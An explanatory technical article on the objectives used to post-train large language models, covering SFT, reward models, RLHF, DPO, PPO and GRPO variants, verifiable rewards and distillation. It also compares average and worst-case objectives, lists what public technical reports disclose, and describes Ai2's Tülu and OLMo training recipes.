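# What public technical reports disclose about frontier post-training objectives

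## Post-training objectives and the documents that describe them

A large language model goes through two broad phases of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training is all the later training that produces the model the public can use. It can include training on example answers, human comparisons between answers, problems with checkable solutions, or the predictions of another model. Each step increases or decreases some quantity, and the step's objective is that quantity together with everything needed to compute it.

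*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes three steps that much later work builds on: train on written demonstrations, fit a model of human preferences, then optimize against that model. A simpler way to learn from preferences followed in 2023, and developers soon added rewards that a program computes by checking the answer.

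The choice of objective matters because it determines which failures training corrects. A model can score well on average and still do very badly on a few kinds of request. This makes it important to check the claim that frontier developers, meaning those who train the most capable models, maximize average reward and do not use worst-case or risk-sensitive objectives. A single published equation can show that a developer maximized an average at one stage, but showing that the same developer never gave bad outcomes extra weight would require an account of every stage.

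### Learning from examples and from comparisons

In the formulas below, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an answer consisting of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$. The model, known in this literature as a policy, gives the answer a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over whatever its subscript specifies, and $D$ is a dataset.

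Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. It minimizes

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The loss falls as the model gives each correct next token a higher probability. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, shows why the logarithm is there. A model that guessed uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give a nine-word sentence a probability of about $2.84\times10^{-41}$, whereas the logarithm of each guess is a manageable −10.37, and the nine simply add up.

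Sources differ even on how to compute this loss. Patel sums over the tokens of an answer, while *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), a survey that puts most current methods into one notation, divides that sum by the answer's length. A thousand-token answer contributes ten times as many terms to the sum as a hundred-token one, and dividing by length gives the two answers equal weight.

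Good example answers are slow to write, and people find it easier to pick the better of two. A reward model turns such choices into a score. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $r_\phi$ the score that the reward model with parameters $\phi$ assigns, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ a function that converts a gap between scores into a probability. A gap of zero means a 50% chance that a labeler prefers the first answer, and a gap of two means about 88%. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model. Only gaps enter the formula, so the scores have no natural zero, and OpenAI shifted its own so that human demonstrations averaged zero.

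For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A reward model trained on such data therefore reduces many conflicting judgments to a single score, which later training maximizes.

### Maximizing reward near a reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to earn a high score without moving too far from where it began:

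$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is expected reward, the average score over prompts and over the answers the policy generates. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen reference model that is usually the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and an unconstrained policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

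OpenAI's own version added a third term to recover performance lost on public language benchmarks. This term was the log-likelihood of ordinary pretraining text, multiplied by another adjustable weight, $\gamma$. Readers could not have inferred it from knowing only that OpenAI had used RLHF.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The derivation takes three steps. First, the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty has a known form, $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Second, one can solve this for the reward: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Third, the reward-model loss uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains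 is a loss on the policy itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

Rafailov and colleagues point out that the pairs the policy currently orders wrongly have the most influence on each training step. Every pair still counts once in the average, but the loss flattens for pairs the policy already orders correctly, as it would in any logistic classifier.

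### Policy gradients, groups and checkable answers

Because the policy produces discrete tokens, a developer cannot differentiate expected reward directly. The usual way round is to sample answers, score them, and make the tokens of better-than-expected answers more likely. The advantage $A_t$ states how much better a token turned out than a baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced for games and simulated robots, maximizes

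$$L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the sample, $\rho_t$ is the factor by which the new policy has changed the token's probability, and clip keeps that factor between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and an advantage of +1, the expression stops increasing at 1.2, so there is no benefit to making the token more than 20% more likely. If the advantage is −1 and the token has become 50% more likely, the expression is −1.5, so clipping does not reduce the penalty. On seven simulated robotics tasks, clipping with $\varepsilon=0.2$ earned a normalized score of 0.82, compared with −0.39 with no limit on the change.

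Schulman and colleagues call the clipped expression a "pessimistic bound", which someone searching reports for worst-case objectives could misread. For each token, the expression takes the minimum of two estimates of the same change, and the objective averages these minimums. This restrains the size of the update but does not single out the worst answer or the worst kind of prompt.

PPO usually gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which predicts future reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without one. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ answers, scores them as $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and compares each with the rest of its group. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, lightly adapted, it maximizes

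$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\,\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D^{(i,t)}_{\text{KL}}\Big)\Big],\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{s},$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $D^{(i,t)}_{\text{KL}}$ is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model at each token.

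If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 when two of four answers are correct, and 1.73 when only one is. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal. Dividing by $s$ therefore changes how much each prompt counts. Later variants of GRPO drop or replace this division and the division by length, which changes the objective that training maximizes.

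The zeros and ones in this example are a verifiable reward: a program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs tests, and no learned reward model takes part. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, gives this approach the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and writes its reward as

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

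with $\alpha=10$. The objective is again expected reward minus a KL penalty. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) has the plain average with rewards of +1 and −1. If $p$ is the share of correct answers, the two averages are $10p$ and $2p-1$. Both rise with $p$, so they rank policies identically as long as there is no penalty. Once there is one, the scale matters: multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing $\beta$ by ten. A published $\beta$ therefore means little without the size of the reward beside it.

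### Learning from a teacher model

Distillation trains a student model to match the token probabilities of a teacher. Write $c$ for the prompt plus the text so far, $a$ for a candidate next token, and $q$ for the teacher's distribution. The two usual losses are

$$\text{forward KL: }\sum_a q(a\mid c)\log\frac{q(a\mid c)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid c)},\qquad \text{reverse KL: }\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid c)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid c)}{q(a\mid c)}.$$

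Forward KL weights the differences between teacher and student log-probabilities by the teacher's probabilities, while reverse KL weights them by the student's. For example, suppose a teacher gives two good tokens 49% each and a bad one 2%. One student spreads its probability evenly over all three, and another puts 96% on the first good token and 2% on each of the others. Forward KL is lower for the even student (0.32 against 1.24), because the concentrated student gives only 2% to a token that the teacher gives 49%. Reverse KL is lower for the concentrated student (0.58 against 0.68), because the even student puts a third of its probability on the token that the teacher gives 2%. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) explains that minimizing forward KL against a fixed dataset amounts to maximum likelihood, which makes forward KL closely related to SFT.

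Developers also choose whether to compare the two models on the teacher's text or the student's. A student trained only on the teacher's solutions gets no guidance once it makes its own mistake. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher provides its probabilities at each step. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, caution that even a capable teacher can mislead when it has to continue from a student's error. Developers may also combine several specialist teachers, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V4.

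Neither formula contains a task reward. If a model's last training stage is pure distillation, "maximizes average reward" at best describes how its teachers were trained.

### Average, worst-case and risk-sensitive objectives

An objective is risk-neutral if it depends on reward only through the average, $\mathbb{E}[R]$. Expected reward minus a KL penalty is therefore risk-neutral towards reward, because the penalty depends on how far the policy is from the reference model, not on how much rewards vary.

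A worst-case objective, or distributionally robust one, considers a set $U$ of possible prompt distributions and maximizes the average reward under the least favorable of them:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{Q\in U}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

If $U$ holds one distribution for each type of prompt, the objective is the average reward on the worst type.

A risk-sensitive objective keeps a single distribution but gives its bad outcomes more weight. One version averages only the worst fraction of outcomes, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk. Another subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The constructed example below has four equally frequent types of prompt.

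| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on arithmetic | 7 | 9 |
| Reward on code | 6 | 8 |
| Reward on summaries | 6 | 7 |
| Reward on medical questions | 5 | 0 |
| **Average (risk-neutral)** | **6** | **6** |
| **Worst type (worst-case)** | **5** | **0** |
| **Average of the worst half (risk-sensitive)** | **5.5** | **3.5** |
| **Mean minus 0.1 × variance (risk-sensitive)** | **5.95** | **4.75** |

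A risk-neutral developer has no reason to prefer either policy. If policy B improves to 10 on arithmetic, that developer should prefer it, whatever happens on medical questions. Policy A is still better under the other three criteria.

The categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest, because a developer can build caution into the reward. If a developer replaces every reward in the table with its square root, policy A now has the higher plain average, 2.45 to 2.12. This objective is still an average of a reward, but it is risk-sensitive with respect to the original scores. Prompt selection can have a similar effect. If a developer includes twice as many medical questions, the averages become 5.8 for A and 4.8 for B. A fixed reweighting like this is still an average over a chosen dataset, but a procedure that kept shifting weight towards whichever question type currently scored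 worst would approach the robust objective.

The distinction partly disappears with a verifiable reward. When a prompt has only two possible rewards, a higher chance of success on that prompt is never worse under any of these criteria. The criteria can differ only in how they trade off success on one prompt against success on another, and a report that gives only the reward for a single answer doesn't specify that tradeoff.

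### Where an objective appears in public

Developers describe training in several kinds of document, most of which are written for purposes other than helping outsiders reconstruct the objective.

| Document | Whom it is for, and why | What it tends to contain about the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Researchers who want to know how a developer built a model and how well it performs | Stages and methods, sometimes with equations and settings |
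| Algorithm paper | Researchers who may adopt a method | An exact general formula, with tests in the authors' own set-up |
| Code and configuration files | Engineers who want to run the training | The actual computation and its values, if the files belong to the released model |
| Model card | People deciding whether and how to use a model | Intended uses, license and test scores, with a short note on training |
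| System card | Readers concerned with safety, including outside evaluators and officials | Risk tests and safeguards, with training in general terms |
| Company post | Customers, the press and the wider public | Often no more than the name of a method |

Of the public documents, papers that introduce an algorithm define the objective most clearly but give the weakest evidence about how any particular product was trained. Rafailov and colleagues defined the DPO loss and tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Evidence that another company used that loss, and with which $\beta$, has to come from that company's own documents. Two reports that both say "DPO" may also refer to different losses. *Tulu 3* reports trying the original DPO loss with $\beta=0.1$ before settling on a version that normalizes for answer length, with $\beta=5$.

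Code can settle points that even a careful report leaves unclear. For the verifiable-reward stage, *Tulu 3* lists trial KL coefficients of 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, but the note below the list gives 0.07 for the final 70-billion-parameter model. The team may have tried values it didn't list, or one of the figures may be a mistake. The configuration file for the final run would show which explanation is right.

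Surveys are secondary sources. Wang and colleagues write that RLHF underlies GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, citing the developers' own publications. This is reasonable evidence that the developers used this family of methods, but it does not show the reward weights, the size of the penalty, or whether later models from the same companies were trained the same way.

"Open" can refer to a model's weights, recipe or data. A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters. Outsiders can then run and modify the model, but they can't read the training loss directly from the parameters. A model has an open recipe if the developer publishes the losses, settings and order of stages in enough detail for others to repeat the training. Open data means that the prompts, example answers and preference pairs are public. A developer can release any of these without the others. Wang and colleagues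 describe OLMo 3 as having all three. A closed developer publishes neither the weights nor the training recipe of its leading models.

Data belongs on the list because every average above is taken over some $D$. If medical questions made up 1% of the prompts for policies A and B, and the other three types shared the rest equally, the same formula and rewards would give averages of 6.32 for A and 7.92 for B. A risk-neutral developer would then choose B, which fails every medical question.

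## What a report must state before its objective is known

An outsider needs seven pieces of information to work out what a training stage optimized for, and the dataset is only one of them. The table below lists them as a checklist. If a model went through several stages, each stage needs its own set of answers.

| Item | What the developer should state | What goes wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
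| Loss | The formula, the clipping range, and how it averages over tokens and answers | Nobody can tell whether long and short answers count equally |
| Reward source | The checker, reward model or judge, and how it turns an answer into a number | The same loss could have trained quite different behavior |
| Reward and task weights | The multiplier on each part of the reward, and each task's share of training | Nobody can tell which gains made up for which losses |
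| Advantage normalization | Whether the developer divides by a standard deviation, and over which answers | The relative weight of hard, medium and easy prompts is unknown |
| Regularizer | The reference model, the form of the penalty and its coefficient | Nobody can tell how much reward the developer gave up to stay near the reference |
| Prompt selection | Which prompts the developer removed or repeated, before and during training | The average is over an unknown set |
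| Checkpoint selection | Which saved version the developer released, and on what test | The released model may be best by a standard that the loss never contained |

Changing the reward source can change the aim of training even if the algorithm stays the same. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that assigns a probability to each of several options. If a correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the model maximizes its expected reward by putting all the probability on the most likely option. *SanSi* subtracts from that reward the probability the model assigned to the option it sampled. With this change, policy-gradient training minimizes the expected Brier score, the squared gap between the assigned probabilities and the actual outcome. If an option is right 70% of the time, the first reward pushes its assigned probability towards 100%, while the second pushes it towards 70%.

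A reader who assumes the standard GRPO formula can just as easily get the regularizer wrong. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) remove the formula's KL penalty by setting $\beta=0$, because a rule that checks answers, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point.

### One algorithm name, two sets of advantages

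Suppose a developer samples eight answers to a prompt and gives each a reward of 0 or 1. If one is correct, the group's mean reward is 0.125, and subtracting it leaves the correct answer with an advantage of 0.875. When $k$ answers are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{k(8-k)}/8$, or 0.331 in this case. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the advantage to about 2.65.

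| | 1 of 8 correct | 4 of 8 correct | 7 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, mean subtracted | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Correct answer, also divided by the standard deviation | 2.65 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| Wrong answer, mean subtracted | −0.125 | −0.5 | −0.875 |
| Wrong answer, also divided by the standard deviation | −0.38 | −1.0 | −2.65 |

The original GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of answers. Liu and colleagues remove this division, along with the division by answer length, and call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". Olmo 3 also leaves out the division by standard deviation, while Nemotron-Cascade 2 keeps it. A reader therefore can't tell from "we trained with GRPO" which rows of the table apply.

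Some differences in this calculation are harmless. Code that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance gives advantages of 2.47 and 0.94 instead of 2.65 and 1.0. Every advantage shrinks by 6.5%, so the balance between prompts stays the same, and only the strength of the reward relative to any KL penalty changes.

### What each version maximizes

The effect of the division is clearest in an idealized case. Assume that the answers come from the current policy, that the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to equal the true ones, and that there is no clipping, KL penalty or division by length. Let $p$ be the policy's chance of success on a prompt. The gradient $\nabla p$ is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise $p$ fastest. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$,

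$$\nabla p=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Probabilities sum to one, so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]=0$, and subtracting the mean reward $p$ from $R$ leaves the average gradient $\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$ unchanged. Mean-centring alone therefore performs gradient ascent on the success rate $p$ itself.

For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it gives

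$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\Big]=\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

A developer can also discard the wrong answers and fine-tune on the correct ones, averaging within each prompt. The update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta\mid R=1\big]=\frac{\nabla p}{p}=\nabla\log p.$$

The factor in front of $\nabla p$ measures how much a small improvement on a prompt counts.

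| Training rule | Quantity it ascends | Weight at $p=0.1$ | Weight at $p=0.5$ | Weight at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Fine-tune on correct answers | $\log p$ | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive all three cases from a more general result. If an answer's advantage depends only on its own reward and on how many of the other answers are correct, training ascends a function of $p$ determined by the advantage rule. For example, dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives approximately the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

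"Fine-tuning on correct answers" is ambiguous. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two estimators that differ only in whether they divide by the number of correct answers to a prompt or by the number of all sampled answers. The first leads towards $\log p$, where $p$ is the success rate, and the second gives $p$ itself. A developer who pools every correct answer into one dataset is optimizing $p$, at least for the first update, because a prompt with seven correct answers appears seven times as often as a prompt with one.

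The contrasts are milder with groups of realistic size. Fine-tuning on the correct answers among eight samples gives a weight of $(1-(1-p)^8)/p$, which is 5.7 at $p=0.1$ instead of 10 and cannot exceed 8. For the division by the standard deviation, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that a group of eight gives only 54% of the large-group gradient at $p=0.05$. They also calculate the effect of the division on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. In the large-group limit, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time contribute 13.9% of the gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In their simulated run with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%.

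*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that GRPO favors prompts of medium difficulty. The paper adds up the absolute advantages in a group, which gives $2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or 8.0 with four of eight answers correct and 5.3 with one. This total measures the size of the push, whereas the weights above measure how much each unit of improvement counts. The two results are compatible because a success rate close to 0 or 1 usually responds little to a push. The prompt with one correct answer gets 66% as much total push as the medium prompt, and would get 44% without dividing by the standard deviation.

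### Attitudes to risk across prompts

Taking square roots made the average reward of policies A and B risk-sensitive because the square root flattens as reward rises. A function of $p$ that flattens as $p$ rises has the same effect across prompts, so losing ten points on one prompt lowers the function's average more than gaining ten on an easier prompt raises it. The constructed cases below compare even and uneven success on two prompts.

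| Success rates on the two prompts | Average $p$ | Average $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | Average $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.16 | −1.20 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.11 | −1.50 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.70 | 1.98 | −0.36 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.70 | 2.03 | −0.40 |

Under $\log p$, the even pair always scores higher. The arcsine curve flattens up to $p=0.5$ and steepens after that, so the even pair scores higher among hard prompts and the uneven pair scores higher among easy ones.

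Developers present dividing by the standard deviation as a way to normalize advantages, and they do not describe it as an attitude to risk. Liu and colleagues call its effect a "question-level difficulty bias" and treat it as a defect to remove. A developer who divides this way is not, strictly speaking, maximizing the average success rate, so the practice is an exception to the claim that developers maximize average reward. But it is little evidence that they optimize for the worst case, because a worst-case objective would not give extra weight to prompts that the model already solves 90% of the time.

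Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of curve matters much. With a single prompt, all the curves have the same optimum. With many prompts, a sufficiently flexible model maximizes every one of them by putting all its probability on correct answers. They see no reason to prefer any of the curves to plain $p$, and compare the dispute to arguing over which of two standard losses is better for classification.

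Their argument is strongest if training can solve nearly every prompt, and much weaker if training stops earlier or if progress on one prompt hurts another. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, the quarter that started out hardest had an average success rate after 150 steps of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Some of that gap may come from faster learning alone, since dividing by a number no larger than 0.5 at least doubles every advantage. The simulation also gave each prompt its own parameter, so progress on one prompt could not hurt another.

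Experiments on language models suggest that the best weighting of prompts depends on the test. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra weight on either hard or easy prompts. Favoring hard prompts worked best on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. On the simpler AMC23 and MATH sets, the model did slightly better with extra weight on easy prompts when it had one attempt per question.

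The reward can produce a similar emphasis without changing the normalization. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, analyze training that counts a prompt as solved if any of $K$ answers is correct. The weight on $\nabla p$ becomes $K(1-p)^{K-1}$. For $K=8$, that is 3.83 at $p=0.1$, 0.06 at $p=0.5$ and practically nothing at $p=0.9$. A developer who trains this way accepts seven failures out of eight on any one prompt while concentrating on the prompts the model rarely solves. This choice can be called cautious across prompts but reckless across the answers to a single prompt.

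### Where the clean result breaks down

The derivation assumed that the answers came from the policy being updated. Developers often take several update steps on one batch, however, and after the first step the clipping in PPO and GRPO can take effect. Thrampoulidis and colleagues limit the arcsine result to the case where it does not. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token in a good answer that started at a probability of 1% is no longer reinforced once it reaches 1.2%, while a token that started at 90% can rise to 100%. Clipping may therefore treat two prompts with the same $p$ differently because of how their answers are worded.

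Division by length has a more systematic effect. In the group with one correct answer, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38, which becomes −0.0038 per token over 100 tokens and −0.00038 over 1,000. Per token, long wrong answers are therefore penalized less than short ones, and short correct answers are reinforced more than long ones. Liu and colleagues argue that this explains part of the growth in answer length that others had taken as a sign of better reasoning. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with Dr. GRPO, its wrong answers were much shorter than under GRPO. But Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

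"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" examines five open-source implementations of PPO and finds that all five divide the loss by answer length, although the PPO formula does not. A technical report can therefore give the correct formula while the training code computes something different, and readers can check this only if the developer also publishes the code that ran.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards prompts whose answers all get the same reward and draws replacements until the batch is full. If each of eight answers is independently correct with probability $p$, they all get the same reward with probability $p^8+(1-p)^8$, which is 43% at $p=0.1$ or $p=0.9$ and under 1% at $p=0.5$. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups on Big-Math at 44%. These groups contribute nothing to the reward gradient, so replacing them from the same pool mainly makes each update stronger and leaves the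 relative weights of the prompts unchanged. If there is a KL penalty, filtering also removes it from the discarded prompts.

Removing prompts permanently, before training starts, is a bigger change. *LongZero* (2026) has a model write its own questions and try to answer them, and keeps a question only if the model has produced both a correct and an incorrect answer. Qwen3-8B kept 13.1% of its questions under this rule. The questions it always failed disappeared from the average, including any it might have learned to solve later in training. A worst-case objective would put most of its weight on those questions. There is still a good reason to drop them, because many turned out on inspection to be faulty, for instance because two source documents gave conflicting values for the same fact.

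A developer can also keep every prompt but draw some more often than others. Moonshot AI did this for Kimi 1.5, favoring prompts that the model tended to fail. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that such sampling in effect multiplies GRPO's gradient by $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on a prompt. At success rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, this changes the weights from 3.33, 2 and 3.33 to 3, 1 and 0.33. The loss is the same in both cases, but easy prompts go from extra weight to very little. Selection and filtering are therefore part of the effective objective, even if a developer describes them under data.

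### Equal task weights can mean two things

Suppose a developer trains on equal shares of mathematics and logic puzzles. All eight answers agree on 20% of the mathematics prompts and 80% of the logic prompts, so 40 mathematics prompts and 10 logic prompts out of every 100 produce a gradient. If the developer fills the batch from the common pool, the two tasks still count equally in the average it maximizes, although most of each update comes from mathematics. If the developer instead fills equal quotas after filtering, it must draw four times as many logic prompts as mathematics prompts, and logic counts four times as much in that average.

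Two developers could truthfully report equal task weights and print the same loss, yet have objectives that rank models differently. For example, one model might solve 90% of the mathematics problems and 40% of the logic problems, while another solves 70% and 55%. With equal weights, the first model scores higher, 0.65 to 0.625. If logic counts four times as much as mathematics, the second scores higher, 0.58 to 0.50.

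Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, use quotas of this kind as part of an explicit worst-case method. They trained Qwen2.5 models on arithmetic puzzles, logic puzzles and pattern induction, and gave more weight to tasks whose rewards were low or improving slowly. They identified weak tasks by their rewards because the GRPO loss can be zero both when every answer is right and when every answer is wrong. Strictly maximizing performance on the worst task made the weights concentrate on one task at a time and swing between tasks, so they softened the rule. On nine tasks, their strongest setting raised worst-task accuracy by 16 percentage points over GRPO with uniform task sampling and by 6 over DAPO, with some loss in average accuracy.

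Ramesh and colleagues update the policy with ordinary GRPO. Their worst-case objective appears in the rule that sets the task weights, so a reader who checked only the policy loss would miss it.

### Choosing which checkpoint to release

Training produces a series of saved models, called checkpoints, and someone must choose one. The hypothetical scores below are for checkpoints from one training run with one loss.

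| Training step | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Average | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 62 | 55 | 78 | 65 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 60 | 70 | 68 | 60 |
| 1,500 | 85 | 66 | 59 | 70 | 59 |

A developer would release the last checkpoint if it chose by average score, the middle one if it chose by the score on the worst task, and the first if its customers cared mainly about instruction following. A developer could therefore maximize average reward at every update and still apply a worst-case standard when choosing which checkpoint to release, and the loss would not reflect that standard.

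Which training objective looks best can also depend on when training stops. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports training a 360-million-parameter model for up to 50 passes over a fixed set of school mathematics problems. GRPO and plain mean-centring reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes. The method that approximates $\log p$ was slower at first, but overtook them at about 30 passes and kept improving to the end. Teams with budgets for 10 and 50 passes could reasonably choose different objectives from the same results.

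Even papers about training objectives can omit the step at which the best checkpoint occurred. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) replicates Dr. GRPO and lists the replication's best checkpoint at step 43 of 67. For the original model, it gives the total number of steps but marks the peak as unavailable because Liu and colleagues had not reported it.

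## Tülu and OLMo: recipes released in full

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, gives the fullest public account of post-training of any developer. Along with the weights, it releases the training data, code, logs and many intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders should therefore have a better chance of completing the checklist for these models than for any other modern model.

The recipe goes back to Tülu 3, which took Meta's Llama 3.1 models through SFT, DPO and then RLVR. Its DPO loss divides each answer's log-probability ratio by the answer's length:

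$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\tfrac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

With $\beta=5$, the multiplier $\beta/|y|$ is 0.1 for a 50-token answer and 0.01 for a 500-token answer, so an answer doesn't gain influence just by being long. The RLVR stage gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer, and the reported KL coefficient for the final 70-billion-parameter model was 0.07.

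Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, applied this recipe to Ai2's own base models and extended the RLVR stage to several rounds. Meta has never released the pretraining data behind Llama 3.1, so Tülu 3 was open only from SFT onwards. Ai2 could publish the data for every stage of OLMo 2.

### Olmo 3 and its branches

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways of post-training the next generation of models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, each with its own data. Instruct's training began from Think's SFT checkpoint. In a trial with the 7B model, starting there raised Instruct's average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the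 7B base model, without SFT or DPO.

The SFT data for the 7B Think model contains about 2.27 million examples. Many of the answers came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two open-weight models from other developers. A third of the examples are solutions to one collection of mathematics problems, in which each problem appears 16 times. The SFT loss is standard, but the repetition makes it count each of these problems 16 times as often as a problem that appears once.

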